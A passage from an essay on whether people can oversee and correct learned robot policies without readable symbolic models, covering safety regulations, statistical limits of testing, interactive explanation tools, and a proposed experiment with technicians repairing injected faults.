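Defenders of learned policies can build on this by arguing that people need a robot to be safe, and that physical limits and extensive testing can make it safe whether or not anyone can read its program. Factories already test readable programs before trusting them, and they have to measure the force the robot uses to "place gently" whether the program is readable or learned.

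Safety rules are largely compatible with this view. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, requires the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to keep them within their defined task and movement space and to let people correct them at any time. Where relevant, such machines must also communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they will do and why. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, relies on risk assessment and on safety functions such as emergency stops and monitored speed limits. These apply regardless of what software computes the motion.

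Neither document requires a symbolic task model. A manufacturer might try to meet the European rule on communication by having the policy generate text, but that text would have to match the robot's movements, and the written reasoning of current policies often does not. The phrase "self-evolving" also applies more clearly to a robot that keeps learning after delivery than to one whose weights stay fixed.

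The number of test runs limits how low a violation rate testing can establish. If a robot completes *n* independent test runs without breaking a rule, the true rate of violations is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean runs, that bound is about 1 percent. To show that the robot breaks the rule less than once in 10,000 runs, the factory would need about 30,000 clean runs and would have to repeat them after retraining. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

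People can test an agent more efficiently by looking for its weak points. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets users specify how a scene starts and ends, then shows them clips of a learned driving agent going from one to the other. One participant saw nothing suspicious in eight clips and changed the query to challenge the agent further, but was so confident by the end that they never tested the last of the possible answers. Such a tool lets people inspect an agent without a readable model, though what they learn depends on the questions they think of.

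Physical limits work well against hazards that depend on speed, force or location. They do not help if the robot slowly and gently puts a defective component in the box of good ones, or pours cleaning fluid into a cup. To prevent such mistakes, someone has to specify which objects belong where, and a symbolic rule is a natural way to do so. The defenders' reply is therefore strong on preventing injury but weaker on correcting one aspect of the robot's behaviour. In a symbolic program, a technician can change the order of two steps and concentrate her tests on the steps this affects. After changing an end-to-end policy, she has much less reason to assume the rest of its behaviour has stayed the same.

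### Testing control directly

Researchers could test whether readable models provide control by training several versions of one robot on the same demonstrations and giving them to technicians who would use such a robot at work. One group would receive a behaviour tree that activates the learned skills. A second would see the same tree on a screen, but an end-to-end policy would choose the movements. The third and fourth groups would also have the end-to-end policy, but the third would correct it with spoken instructions and the fourth with new demonstrations.

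The researchers would introduce faults in different parts of each system, such as a wrong order of steps, a detector that misreads a label and a skill that presses too hard. Before each run, participants would say what they expected the robot to do and how sure they were. They would then have to stop the robot if necessary, find the fault and repair it. Afterwards, the researchers would test whether the repair worked and whether it had changed the robot's performance on other tasks.

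Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one between Eiband's two displays, 84 versus 64 percent, would take about 75 people per group if each gave one answer, and fewer if each gave several. The faulty skill is the most important case because nothing in the tree is wrong, so a technician can find the problem only by doubting a label.

The second group would show how much of the tree's apparent benefit is reassurance. They would see the same steps as the first group, but their edits would not affect the robot. If they still felt just as much in control, questionnaires about trust and ease of use could not be used to judge whether the tree gives people control, and only the predictions and repairs would be evidence.
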